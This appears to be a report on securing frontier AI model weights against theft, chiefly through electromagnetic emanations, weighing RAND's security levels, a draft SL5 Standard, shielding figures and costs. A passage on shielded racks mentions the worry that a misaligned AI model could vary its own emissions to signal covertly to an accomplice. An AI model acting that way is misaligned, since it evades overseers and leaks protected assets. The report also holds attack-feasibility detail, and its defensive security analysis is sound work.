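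Isolating a network removes the fast connection that makes network theft convenient, but intrusion is still possible. RAND cites a study of 17 malware programs that reached isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. One expert told RAND that unintended communications between supposedly isolated classified networks and the internet occurred about 300 times a year. In the feasibility table, getting into an isolated network scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, while side channels score 2 and 3. An isolated facility is thus the first setting in which the two routes have similar feasibility scores.

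Commercial use limits how far a developer can isolate model weights, because customers expect the model to answer at any hour. At RAND's highest security level, weights stay on a completely isolated network except in production, and RAND calls for new hardware to protect the copies that serve customers. A developer that uses a model only for internal research could isolate it more fully.

### The dispute over output-rate limits

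An output-rate limit has to slow a thief without obstructing legitimate work. In one of RAND's examples, a server has one connection for incoming code and data and another that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take 285 years. The limit works equally well against a hacker and a disgruntled researcher, provided that it applies to every outgoing path.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful for preventing theft and fairly convenient for developers to adopt. Others thought it wouldn't stop theft and would severely harm legitimate work.

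The supporters' case is easiest to see for research. Most experiments produce a graph, a score or some text, none of which needs a terabyte. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. The time to steal a model is then its size divided by the combined quota:

| Data the thief needs | One account | All 50 accounts |
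|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, the full file | 83 years | 20 months |
| 500 GB, rounded to 4 bits | 42 years | 10 months |
| 100 GB, a useful part | 8 years | 2 months |

The last row assumes, as RAND advises, that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. A thief can shrink the weights by rounding them, and may need only part of a model that uses a "mixture of experts", a common design in which each token uses only some of the weights.

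The quotas stop one corrupt researcher but do much less against an intruder who takes over the system that manages all 50 accounts. Together the accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the ceiling RAND proposes elsewhere of 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. To meet that ceiling, a developer would have to cut each quota to about 17 megabytes a month, which would make the complaint about harm to legitimate work more plausible. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals already assume full access to the weights.

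Skeptics have a stronger argument where a model serves the public. If a large service produces 1 million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, its normal output is 4 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about three days. A cap on output would have to be above that rate to avoid interrupting the service, so it would hardly slow a thief who could use the whole connection.

Supporters can answer that no single machine needs the whole allowance. If 1,000 groups of accelerators share the work equally and each has its own cap, stealing a terabyte through one group would take about eight years, and customers would notice stolen data replacing their answers. But the groups run the same software, so one flaw could compromise them all. A thief who used 1 percent of every group's output could finish in about 290 days and might go unnoticed.

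The experts may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Output limits look strong for machines that do internal research and for stored weights that don't serve users directly. For a large commercial service, their strength depends on separate caps, hardware that an intruder can't reprogram, and someone inspecting the outgoing data.

A thief limited by an effective cap on network transfers could carry out a drive, look for a less protected copy, or use another method that avoids the network. The cap makes collecting radiation from the accelerators relatively more attractive, but it doesn't make that radiation easier to read.

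### AI systems as burglars' tools

AI may change how difficult these routes are relative to one another. The seven that RAND marked as likely to change very rapidly include social engineering, password cracking and the search for flaws in machine-learning software, but not side channels.

Nevo expects AI models to give less well-funded attackers abilities that once required a state. He also expects attackers to benefit first, because they can try a new tool at once, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it without breaking anything. If he is right, a state with a fixed budget could attempt more intrusions, and weaker groups could attempt them too.

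Software would help an emanation operation less, at least in its physical stages. Someone would still have to rent a room beside the data center, and software can't shorten the time needed to record a million traces. It can improve the analysis, as neural networks have already done for key recovery on small chips.

Easier network intrusion is first a reason to strengthen network defenses. But it also makes encrypted files easier to steal, so an encrypted model's security depends more on keeping its key secret, including from anyone who could recover it from the emanations of the hardware that handles it.

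### The routes side by side

The table below compares the routes for stealing a 1-terabyte model. The ratings of cost, detection and reuse are judgments based on the cases and experiments above, and they assume an attacker with a state's resources.

| Route | Access needed | Share of the weights | Time | Attacker's cost | Chance of detection | Reuse on other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
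| Network intrusion | Software flaw or stolen login | All, if readable | 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, or months if hidden | Low to moderate with existing tools | Moderate, higher for fast transfers | High until vendors fix the flaw |
| Insider | One employee, or two under a two-person rule | All that the employee can copy | About half an hour, after months of recruitment | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low for a recruit, higher for trained candidates |
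| Supply chain | Control of a supplier, its code or a delivery | All, if the implant can read the weights and send them out | Months or years to prepare | High | Low at first | Very high |
| Physical theft | Entry to the building | All that the stolen equipment holds, but often encrypted | Hours, after planning | Moderate to high | Very high | Low |
| Emanations, reading weights | Receiver near the accelerators, or a probe on each | Parts of small networks in experiments | Unknown for a frontier model | Very high | Low outside, high at the chip | High for the same chip, but each site needs new work |
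| Emanations, reading a key | Receiver near the decrypting machine, plus the encrypted file | All that the key unlocks | Seconds to minutes for small devices, unknown for servers | Moderate to high | Low for the receiver, moderate for the file theft | High for the same hardware |
| Planted transmitter | Implant beside the weights or key, plus a receiver | All, if the implant can read them | Days to centuries for weights, usually under a second for a key | High | Moderate for weights, low for a key | Moderate |

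## What the security tiers require against emanations

RAND's security levels include no measure aimed at emanations until SL4, largely because of how RAND sorted its measures. At SL3, a developer does search its premises for unauthorized devices about once a month, which might turn up a recorder hidden beside a rack.

RAND placed each defense in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant attack route. Side channels score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so the defenses against them start at SL4. If the experts had given OC4 a 1, the same procedure would have put those defenses at SL5. That 2 is among the least certain scores in the table, so it only weakly supports requiring emanation protection at SL4. But RAND did not follow the scores mechanically. It revised the levels in further rounds with the experts. Nevo's later paper on SL5 still lists leaked emanations among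 the attack routes.

### Separate rooms at SL4

At SL4, a developer has to protect the machines that store or use the weights against eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". In an appendix, RAND gives the examples that the machines should not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible from a window, or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. RAND does not require full TEMPEST protection at this level, meaning something like a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a secure room where US agencies handle their most closely guarded intelligence.

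These precautions keep receivers at a distance but add no shielding. Distance helps against attacks that have worked only close to the target, such as Kraken's test at 1 meter and the fastest planted transmitter, which needed a receiver within 3 meters. An ordinary wall adds little protection. Kuhn read a laptop screen through three plasterboard walls, and Genkin and colleagues recovered a private key from the next room. SL4 would therefore not reliably stop a neighbor with a good antenna from reading a screen or attacking a slow cryptographic key operation.

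The rule about rooms has a bigger effect on developers that rent their computing power. RAND concludes that a cloud service fails SL4 unless it keeps the developer's hardware in at least a separate room.

Some other SL4 measures also hinder planted transmitters, although RAND lists them under different headings. Technicians remove communication parts that the machines do not need, such as Wi-Fi modules, antennas, speakers and cameras, and nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the machines. These measures eliminate ready-made radios and nearby receivers, but the machines cannot work without memory chips and changing processor loads, which researchers have turned into transmitters.

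RAND also calls for confidential computing at SL4, on chips that resist physical attack. Such chips should make it harder to place a probe against the silicon. In mid-2024, confidential computing on GPUs did not include that protection.

### Top Secret rules at SL5

RAND's summary of SL5 lists advanced measures against side channels, such as noise injection and time delays. The appendix shows that RAND means noise and delays on the protected machines' external data connections, not radio noise around the servers. These measures make it harder to infer anything from the exact content and timing of the machines' output.

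RAND also requires constant inference time, so the time a computation takes must not depend on the values of the weights. If a chip skipped multiplications by zero, for example, a fast answer would suggest that many weights were zero. But constant timing doesn't stop the chip from radiating. The Kraken attack relies on bit flips, which occur however long the computation takes. Steadier timing might even help an eavesdropper, who has to align thousands of traces.

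The SL5 requirement that does cover emanations is much more general. Any system that contains the weights or has access to them needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the US category for intelligence so sensitive that even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate approval to see it. RAND refers developers to the government's technical specifications for building SCIFs and to the responsible agencies for the full requirements, but does not ask for government accreditation. The requirement includes no shielding figure or estimate of what someone could learn about a model with an antenna.

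SL5 is more specific about attackers who get inside. Staff frequently inspect every device on the isolated network, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables, and nobody may work on the system alone. In one of RAND's two storage designs, the weights never leave hardware modules with tamperproof enclosures. RAND wants these enclosures to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. That standard has only four levels, so a developer would have to ask the agencies what RAND meant.

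### Disagreement about SL4 and SL5

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. RAND reports opinions ranging from a belief that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to a belief that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Under either extreme, shielding would serve little purpose, because it would be unnecessary or futile.

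The most controversial measures were the ones experts expected to most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND highlights two disputes, over how many people should have access to the weights and over output-rate limits, but mentions none over shielding at these levels.

The experts also agreed more on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security. A developer can therefore infer little from the inclusion of emanation protection in SL4 and SL5 about how much the experts thought it would help. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

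### Shielded rooms and racks in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues turn the general requirement for SL5 into construction rules. They wrote their draft as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, and focused on measures that take years to prepare. They divide a facility into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Every machine on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, and so must every place where staff use that network, including remote offices.

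The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must block radio and light. Dedicated power conditioning keeps outsiders from learning anything through the power line. All equipment is wired, and technicians disable or remove any wireless parts.

Machines in the Weight Enclaves that process protected models also need shielded racks. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, so only one ten-billionth of the power gets out. This range includes the 2,565 MHz clock frequency that Kraken's radio was tuned to. The racks shield machines in the same room from one another and, if the room itself is shielded, provide a second barrier.

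Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for the racks, each in one sentence. The first is that states can extract sensitive information from electromagnetic emissions, and the second is that an advanced AI model might vary its own emissions to communicate covertly. The second threat goes beyond the planted transmitters that academics have studied, because it wouldn't require an attacker to plant anything. The model would need an accomplice with a receiver and some influence over its hardware's workload, perhaps through the text it generates. Thiergart and colleagues cite no demonstration of this. They treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat but leave measures specific to it for later versions.

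The draft relies on tamper protection against an attacker who gets a probe to the chip. This protection has to cover the compute cores and every other place where data is unencrypted, and it may include erasing the data when a sensor detects an intrusion. Shielded racks help less against this kind of attack because someone has to open them for maintenance.

### The government documents behind the draft

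Most of the draft's physical requirements refer to US government documents. The table shows what each one covers.

| Document | Subject | Use in the SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 and ICS 705-1 (2010) | The intelligence community's directive on SCIFs and its physical and technical standards | Basis for Red Zones |
| ICS 705-02 (2016) | Accrediting SCIFs and sharing them between agencies | Background, since the company accredits its own site |
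| Technical specifications for ICD/ICS 705 (version 1.5, 2020) | Construction and management of SCIFs in detail | Walls, soundproofing and alarms |
| NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 (1992) | Laboratory tests of the electromagnetic emanations of equipment | Radio shielding and power conditioning of Red Zones |
| DFARS 252.239-7000 (2019) | A defense contract clause on compromising emanations | Cited alongside TEMPEST/1-92 |
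| NSA 94-106 | Specification for shielded enclosures | Shielded racks |
| CNSSI 7003 (2015) | Protected distribution systems, such as hardened and alarmed conduits | Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone |

Thiergart and colleagues cite TEMPEST/1-92 as the source for shielding rooms and conditioning their power. It does not quite fit that use, because it is a laboratory test standard and those are matters of construction. It can help a developer find out how strongly a server radiates, but the developer also has to know how much of that radiation the walls should stop.

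Applying NSA 94-106 to racks may also be difficult. An accelerator rack needs thick power cables, many network links and a lot of cooling, and each opening they require in the metal could leak signals. Optical fibers reduce the problem for network links because they carry light and do not radiate at radio frequencies. If the links between accelerators are encrypted, as the draft requires, the signals from any copper cables outside the racks reveal much less.

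The draft gives a single figure for the whole frequency range and does not distinguish between electric and magnetic fields. That matters at low frequencies, where magnetic fields pass through metal more easily, as in the ODINI and MAGNETO experiments.

A private company may also have trouble checking its own work. The reference list cites copies of TEMPEST/1-92 and NSA 94-106 on unofficial websites, and RAND says developers should ask government bodies for the complete TS/SCI requirements. In the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a Red Zone passes. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection.

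### TEMPEST zones and rack attenuation

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided which TEMPEST zone classification Red Zones should have, so a builder working from their draft knows that a Red Zone needs shielding but not how much. Zoning rates a location by how much a signal weakens between the equipment and the nearest place an eavesdropper could use. In open air, a receiver 100 meters away gets a signal 20 decibels weaker than one at 10 meters. A data center with a wide fenced area around it could therefore provide the same protection with less shielding than an office that shares a wall with another tenant.

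It also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels. One way to approach this is to work backwards from the amount of data that a developer can afford to lose. As an example of an output-rate limit at SL4, RAND suggests that no more than 5 percent of the size of the weights should leave per year across all connections. For a terabyte, this is

R = 0.05 × 8 × 10^12 bits / 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 12.7 kbit/s

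Suppose the same allowance applied to radio, and an attacker had planted a transmitter with a 20 MHz channel. Without shielding, its signal would reach the receiver at 20 decibels above the noise. By Shannon's formula, about 54 decibels of shielding would limit the channel to 12.7 kbit/s. If the attacker used an antenna with 16 decibels more gain, the developer would need about 70 decibels of shielding.

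Shielding in that range would also defeat the known methods of reading weights from unintended radiation. With 60 decibels of shielding, Kraken's test at 1 meter would need 2 trillion traces instead of 2 million. Collecting them at 100 a second would take about 630 years, and a real theft would need more accurate results than that test gave.

If the receiver is outside the building, the room's shielding also counts, because the decibels of successive barriers roughly add up. A rack with 40 decibels of shielding in a room with another 40 would exceed the 70 in the example. Shielding the rack alone to 100 decibels makes sense if the developer expects a receiver inside the room, a much stronger transmitter, or badly maintained doors and seals.

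The same planted radio could send a 256-bit key through 70 decibels of shielding in about a second and through 100 decibels in about 15 minutes. The full specification makes this slower and easier to interrupt, but does not prevent it. Under these assumptions, a reduced specification looks sufficient to prevent theft of the weights, but even the full one is not enough to protect a key that unlocks the whole model. Splitting the key would help more.

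Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether Weight Enclaves should be separated by rack, room or building, and how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. The pipes and cables of these shared systems can carry emanations past the shielding between zones.

### Weights and keys, or algorithms as well

According to Thiergart and colleagues, a developer needs to meet only a subset of the SCIF rules. The subset depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, and the theft of algorithms. Their draft does not list the requirements for each case. They add that SL5 may require an updated version of ICD 705 with extra rules for AI data centers.

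A developer who wants to protect only weights and keys could probably relax the rules on soundproofing and windows in a hall without desks, since terabytes of weights are too much data to leak as sound. The remaining reason for soundproofing would be to stop planted code from sending a key as sound, as in the MOSQUITO experiment, but removing the speakers is a more direct fix than thickening the walls.

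Power conditioning is similar. The *Bit2Watt* measurements suggest that the signal that gets past a server's power supply is too slow to carry a terabyte but could carry an encryption key. A developer whose accelerators hold only short-lived keys for small parts of the model would lose little if one leaked this way.

The choice makes the most difference in the offices. If researchers use the protected network from a remote site, their screens may show code, plans and experimental results, which an eavesdropper can read far more easily than weights. A developer that wants to protect algorithms as well as weights therefore has a good reason to shield the offices, while one that cares only about weights could probably use less protection there, provided nobody in the office handles keys.

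### NIST, FAI and a new design from RAND

US government guidance for commercial AI data centers is at an early stage. In July 2026, NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for public comment written by its computer security division and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft compares AI data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative", so a developer looking for rules on shielded rooms will have to wait for that work.

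The NIST draft uses "zone" in a different sense from the SL5 Standard's Red Zones. Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center by what its machines do, into zones for computing, data storage, access and management. A machine's zone does not indicate what kind of walls surround it.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), deals with emanations more directly. It examines where widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, fall short for a data center that trains frontier models and has a single owner and user. Its executive summary lists six gaps, including physical security and emanations. FAI finds that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls except for classified environments.

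Its near-term recommendations cover other matters, such as the networks that manage the hardware, storing model copies during training, and incident response plans. FAI does advise operators to start from SP 800-53 and adapt it. That catalog has a control for emanations, which Thiergart and colleagues use, but under that control, an organization follows national policy based on the category or classification of its information. A company's model weights normally have no government classification, so the company still has to decide how much protection they need.

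RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design strictly separates the parts of the system, connects them with data diodes (hardware that lets data through in only one direction), and uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now argues that developers can build these facilities with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

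The design summary does not mention emanations. Data diodes and partitions control what passes through cables, so they would not weaken a signal picked up by an antenna outside. Fixed and verified software would make it harder to plant code that leaks data through emanations. It might also help a passive eavesdropper, who could practice on an identical machine knowing that updates would not change the signal. Because RAND describes the facilities as SL5, RAND's earlier requirement for protection equivalent to TS/SCI presumably still applies.

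### The developers' positions

AI developers have published their own frameworks, which tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities. RAND looked at these frameworks in 2024, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and found that they often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. They therefore omitted shielding along with most other defenses, so the omission does not show that the companies had considered shielding and rejected it.

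Security staff from these companies have since contributed to the SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer, among others, but note that the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The draft includes shielded racks, but these contributions don't commit either company to building any.

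By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 now. A company could support that goal and still doubt that it will ever need a shielded hall.

### Rules written for documents

The emanation measures have different origins, and only some of them come from an analysis of how a thief might steal weights.

| Measure | Reason given | Origin |
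|---|---|---|
| Separate room away from windows and thin walls (SL4) | Eavesdropping and simple TEMPEST attacks | Expert scores for weight theft |
| Protection equivalent to TS/SCI (SL5) | None specific to emanations from AI hardware | Rules for classified information |
| Radio shielding and power conditioning of Red Zones (SL5 Standard) | Signals leaving through the air or the power line | Rules for classified information |
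| Shielded racks (SL5 Standard) | Extraction by states and covert signals from AI models | AI-specific reasons with an NSA shielding figure |

Developers have good reason to borrow the classified rules. The agencies that wrote them have secret knowledge of what foreign services can collect, while developers must rely on public experiments, which have lagged decades behind governments in the past. A company that follows the government's rules benefits somewhat from that knowledge without having access to it. And if FAI is right that standards for unclassified data centers rarely deal with emanations adequately, developers have few alternatives.

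However, a single page of a classified document can contain the whole secret, so rules for documents have to prevent an eavesdropper from recovering even a small readable part. RAND considers it unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful enough to a thief to need protection. An eavesdropper could get a page from one good capture of a screen, but would have to recover a model's weights layer by layer. Weights may therefore need less shielding than documents.

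Keys, like documents, are small, and capturing a key once exposes everything it unlocks. The borrowed rules therefore suit key-management rooms and offices with sensitive screens better than they suit a hall full of accelerators.

To decide how much shielding the hall needs, a developer would want to know how strongly a working rack radiates, where an eavesdropper could put a receiver, and how many traces an attack on a large language model needs. Neither RAND's benchmarks nor the SL5 Standard contains such an analysis. The 100-decibel figure comes from a specification for shielded enclosures, and nobody has shown that a frontier model needs that much shielding or that less would be safe.

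## Cost-effectiveness of emanation protection against other defenses

A developer that doesn't know how much shielding its data hall needs can still estimate what a given reduction in risk is worth, and whether spending the same money on other defenses would reduce risk more. The answer depends heavily on how well the developer has protected the weights against other methods of theft.

### Independent routes

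Suppose that an attacker tries every route, and that success or failure on one has no effect on the others. Let p_i be the chance that route i succeeds at some point during the life of the facility. The developer keeps the model only if every route fails, so

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × ... × (1 − p_n)

If p_e is the chance of theft through emanations, closing that route completely lowers the chance of theft by

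gain = p_e × (chance that every other route fails)

The second factor appears because shielding makes no difference if the attacker gets the model some other way.

The numbers in the table are invented. An attack through emanations has a 2 percent chance of success, and the attacker's other routes are a network intrusion, an insider and a corrupted supplier.

| | Weak defenses elsewhere | Strong defenses elsewhere |
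|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on the three rival routes | 50%, 40%, 30% | 5% each |
| Chance that all three fail | 21% | 85.7% |
| Chance of theft, emanations open | 79.4% | 16.0% |
| Chance of theft, emanations closed | 79.0% | 14.3% |
| Gain from closing emanations | 0.42 points | 1.7 points |
| Gain from making a network intrusion one point less likely | 0.41 points | 0.88 points |

When other defenses are weak, perfect shielding reduces risk about as much as lowering the network attacker's chance of success from 50 to 49 percent, which an overdue software update alone might achieve. When they are strong, shielding reduces risk about as much as lowering that chance from 5 to 3 percent, which could be difficult and expensive.

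In 2025, AI companies were much closer to the weak column. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), none met SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Companies may have improved since then, but they had a lot to improve.

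The gain is proportional to p_e, the chance that emanations alone yield the model, so estimating p_e at 20 percent instead of 2 makes the gain ten times larger. The 2 percent estimate is not comparable with RAND's higher score for side channels, because that score also counts partial steps toward obtaining the model.

### Attackers who choose or combine routes

A real attacker probably won't try every route. If it tries only the one most likely to work, the chance of theft is the largest p_i, and shielding doesn't reduce that chance while any other route is more likely to work than emanations. In the example, shielding doesn't help even when the other defenses are strong, because another route still has a 5 percent chance of success, compared with 2 percent for emanations. If the developer got all three other routes down to 1 percent, shielding would reduce the chance of theft from 2 to 1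 percent.

Jaikaran and Benson (2026) write in *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo to Senator Ron Wyden, that ordinary cyberattacks give attackers direct access to data so often that indirect collection is unnecessary "except in the most unique circumstances". But they add that a foreign intelligence service may sometimes prefer to collect emanations, because passive collection carries less risk of detection.

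An attacker who fears discovery may choose a route with a lower chance of success. Suppose the attacker values the model at 100 and loses 8 if the victim discovers the attempt. A network intrusion with a 5 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of discovery is worth 5 − 4 = 1. An attempt with an antenna that has a 2 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of discovery is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the attacker chooses the antenna.

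If the developer then shields the building, the attacker turns to the network. The developer is more likely to notice this attempt, but the chance of theft rises from 2 to 5 percent. Shielding can therefore make theft more likely if the developer neglects its network.

Attackers can also combine routes, which makes emanation protection more valuable. For example, if the strong column also included an attacker with a 30 percent chance of copying the encrypted weights and then a 20 percent chance of recovering the key from emanations, that would add a route with a 6 percent chance of success. Closing every route that depends on emanations would then lower the chance of theft by 6.8 percentage points instead of 1.7. Closing the key route alone would provide 5.0 of those points, so most of the benefit would come from protecting the machines that handle keys.

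### RAND's claim about gaps

Defending against one route of attack can lower the overall chance of theft even if the other routes are left as they are. If the routes are independent and weakly defended, cutting a network attacker's chance of success from 50 to 5 percent lowers the overall chance from 79 to 61 percent. The main support for closing every route is RAND's statement that investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps" in another, which is too strong if taken literally.

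However, network security alone cannot reduce the total risk below that of the largest remaining gap, which here is the insider, at 40 percent. Emanations set a minimum of only 2 percent. That matters little to a developer with a 79 percent chance of losing its model, but a great deal to one that wants to keep the total below 5 percent, because emanations would account for two-fifths of that limit.

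The claim is more accurate for an attacker who picks the easiest route. After the same improvement to the network, that attacker recruits an insider instead, so a 45-point improvement reduces the chance of theft by only 10 points. But by this reasoning, emanations should also come last, because shielding has no value until the developer has closed every easier route. The reasoning therefore supports fixing the biggest gap first rather than fixing all of them at once.

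The claim applies best to emanations at a facility with very strong network defenses. RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, eight layers would let through 0.4 percent. An attacker with an antenna across the street would bypass the network's layers and still have a 2 percent chance of success, five times the network attacker's chance.

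Some defenses work against several kinds of attacker at once. Splitting a key among several machines, for example, makes it harder for a dishonest employee, a network intruder or an eavesdropper to get it. Spending on such defenses can partly make up for missing shielding.

RAND's advice on spending is more selective than its claim about gaps. It generally recommends that a developer have mature controls at one security level before paying for the next, because cost and effort rise significantly between levels. But a developer that must reach several levels within a few years may need to start early on measures with long lead times.

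### Published prices

Most public prices for emanation protection are decades old. GAO's *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), an audit of the Defense Department for Congress, gives an Air Force estimate that protection added about 25 percent to the price of equipment. Industry sources told the auditors that protected equipment could cost more than twice as much as ordinary equipment.

The audit also reports that the Air Force told one contractor to build a shielded enclosure for half a million dollars or more. When the contractor objected, a TEMPEST specialist evaluated the site and found that other measures would provide adequate protection for about $90,000. Another contractor saved an estimated $800,000 after an evaluation showed that it did not need two planned enclosures. US consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1986, so the first contractor's enclosure would cost at least $1.5 million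 today if its price had risen at the same rate.

The Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (1994), a report to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, describes a more extreme case in a passage reproduced in Libarynth's *All you Ever Wanted to Know About TEMPEST*. Two secret American programs in the same building demanded complete separation and TEMPEST protection so that neither could detect the other's emanations. The cost of renovating the building rose from $1.5 million to $3 million. The commission did not say how the increase was split between shielding and separating the work areas.

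Shielded racks are on the market, though prices are harder to find. ETS-Lindgren lists no price for its *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure*, which has built-in power filters and metal vents that block radio waves, and provides up to 80 decibels of protection. The 80 decibels is 20 less than the SL5 Standard's full specification, but more than the 70 in the earlier example of a planted transmitter. Fans cool this rack, but a rack of current AI accelerators can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat and usually needs liquid cooling, so a developer would probably have to commission its own design.

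The price of a shielded room depends on how much protection the developer wants. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that the foil-lined drywall in the ICD 705 guidance will not reach the performance of NSA 94-106, which requires metal on all six sides and special doors and filters. A quote for a foil-lined room is therefore a poor guide to the cost of stronger shielding.

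Small rooms cost more per square foot. Adamo Security, which builds secure facilities, warns in *The top factors and applications that increase the price of building* that halving the size of a 600-square-foot SCIF will not halve its price. But larger rooms are harder to buy ready-made. A US military guide specification for modular shielded enclosures, available on the online building-standards library WBDG, covers only those under 50 square meters. Designers of larger ones have to consult a specialist office first. A room for key-management hardware fits easily within that limit, but a 5,000-square-meter hall is 100 times the limit.

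Using distance to protect against emanations costs little where land is cheap. A strip 100 meters wide around a hall measuring 100 by 50 meters covers about 6 hectares, which would cost $1.5 million at an assumed $250,000 per hectare. In a city, the land may not be available at any price.

Most of the cost of the other defenses is staff time. The table's figures for vetting and an isolated network are based on the assumptions that vetting costs $20,000 per person and that the network makes researchers, who each cost $1 million a year, 5 percent less productive.

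| Measure | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100-meter strip of land around a hall | $1.5 million | Assumed land price |
| Protected equipment | 25% to over 100% extra | GAO, 1986 |
| Shielded enclosure | $500,000 or more | GAO, 1986 |
| Cheaper measures instead of that enclosure | About $90,000 | GAO, 1986 |
| Separation and TEMPEST protection for two programs | $1.5 million | Joint Security Commission, 1994 |
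| Vetting 50 people | $1 million | Assumed |
| Isolated network for 500 researchers | $25 million a year | Assumed |
| Full-scale SL5 facilities with all their defenses | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo, 2025 |

Vetting and land are cheap enough that a developer can pay for both without much analysis. An isolated network costs far more, but it protects against the routes attackers are most likely to use.

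### A break-even price for a GPU hall

None of these prices is for shielding a hall full of accelerators, but a developer can calculate the most it should be willing to pay:

break-even cost = (reduction in the chance of theft) × (loss from a theft)

The table applies this to the gains from closing the emanation route in the first example.

| Loss from a theft | Weak defenses elsewhere | Strong defenses elsewhere |
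|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4.2 million | $17 million |
| $10 billion | $42 million | $170 million |
| $100 billion | $420 million | $1.7 billion |

Which row applies depends on whose loss is counted. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised AI system, and that those that spend heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't. A company that stands to lose $1 billion might therefore reasonably decline to buy shielding that would be well worth its price to the country as a whole. Nevo proposes, among other measures, that the government help hardware makers build emission controls into standard designs, which would lower the price for everyone.

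A developer with strong defenses that would lose $10 billion if its weights were stolen should pay up to $170 million for emanation protection. If its hall is 100 meters long, 50 wide and 8 high, the floor, ceiling and walls total 12,400 square meters. Shielding the hall would then break even at about $14,000 per square meter, including doors, filters and openings for pipes and cables. The developer could get a contractor's quote to find out whether the work would cost less than that.

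The indirect costs may be larger than the quoted price. If the hall and its equipment cost $5 billion and stay useful for five years, each day of delay wastes $2.7 million, and nine weeks would use up the whole $170 million. With weak defenses, about two weeks would cancel the benefit. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* warns of major delays, or even a complete redesign, if the builder learns only during construction that the ventilation needs waveguides, the metal vents that block radio waves.

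Cooling could also be expensive. An extra 3 megawatts for fans and pumps would cost only about $1.6 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if shielded racks ran hotter and the developer had to slow its accelerators by 3 percent, it would lose $150 million worth of computing over the life of the hall.

A shield also needs upkeep, because worn door seals and badly filtered cables let signals out. Electronic Design's *Building a Shielded Room Is Not Construction 101* notes that a shielded room built by an ordinary builder will probably have many electronic leaks, which can take a long time to find and fix. GAO found that the military services lacked trained staff for inspections, and five contractors said the Air Force had never inspected their TEMPEST installations.

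Poor upkeep of a shielded room matters more for keys than for weights. If the door stands open for an hour a day, an eavesdropper who needs years of recordings to recover the weights can record at full strength for only a twenty-fourth of that time, but one who needs a few minutes of signal to recover a key can get it all on the first day.

### Building now or later

Shielding a hall is much easier before the machines arrive. GCSB's *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, describes infrastructure as very expensive and time-consuming to retrofit and recommends assessing the threat as early as possible. Thiergart and colleagues likewise warn that developers cannot add SL5 capabilities at short notice.

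A developer could shield a hall in stages. During construction, it could lay a shielded floor, route cables and pipes through a few openings, and leave room for filters. It could then add the filters and the remaining shielding if the threat grew.

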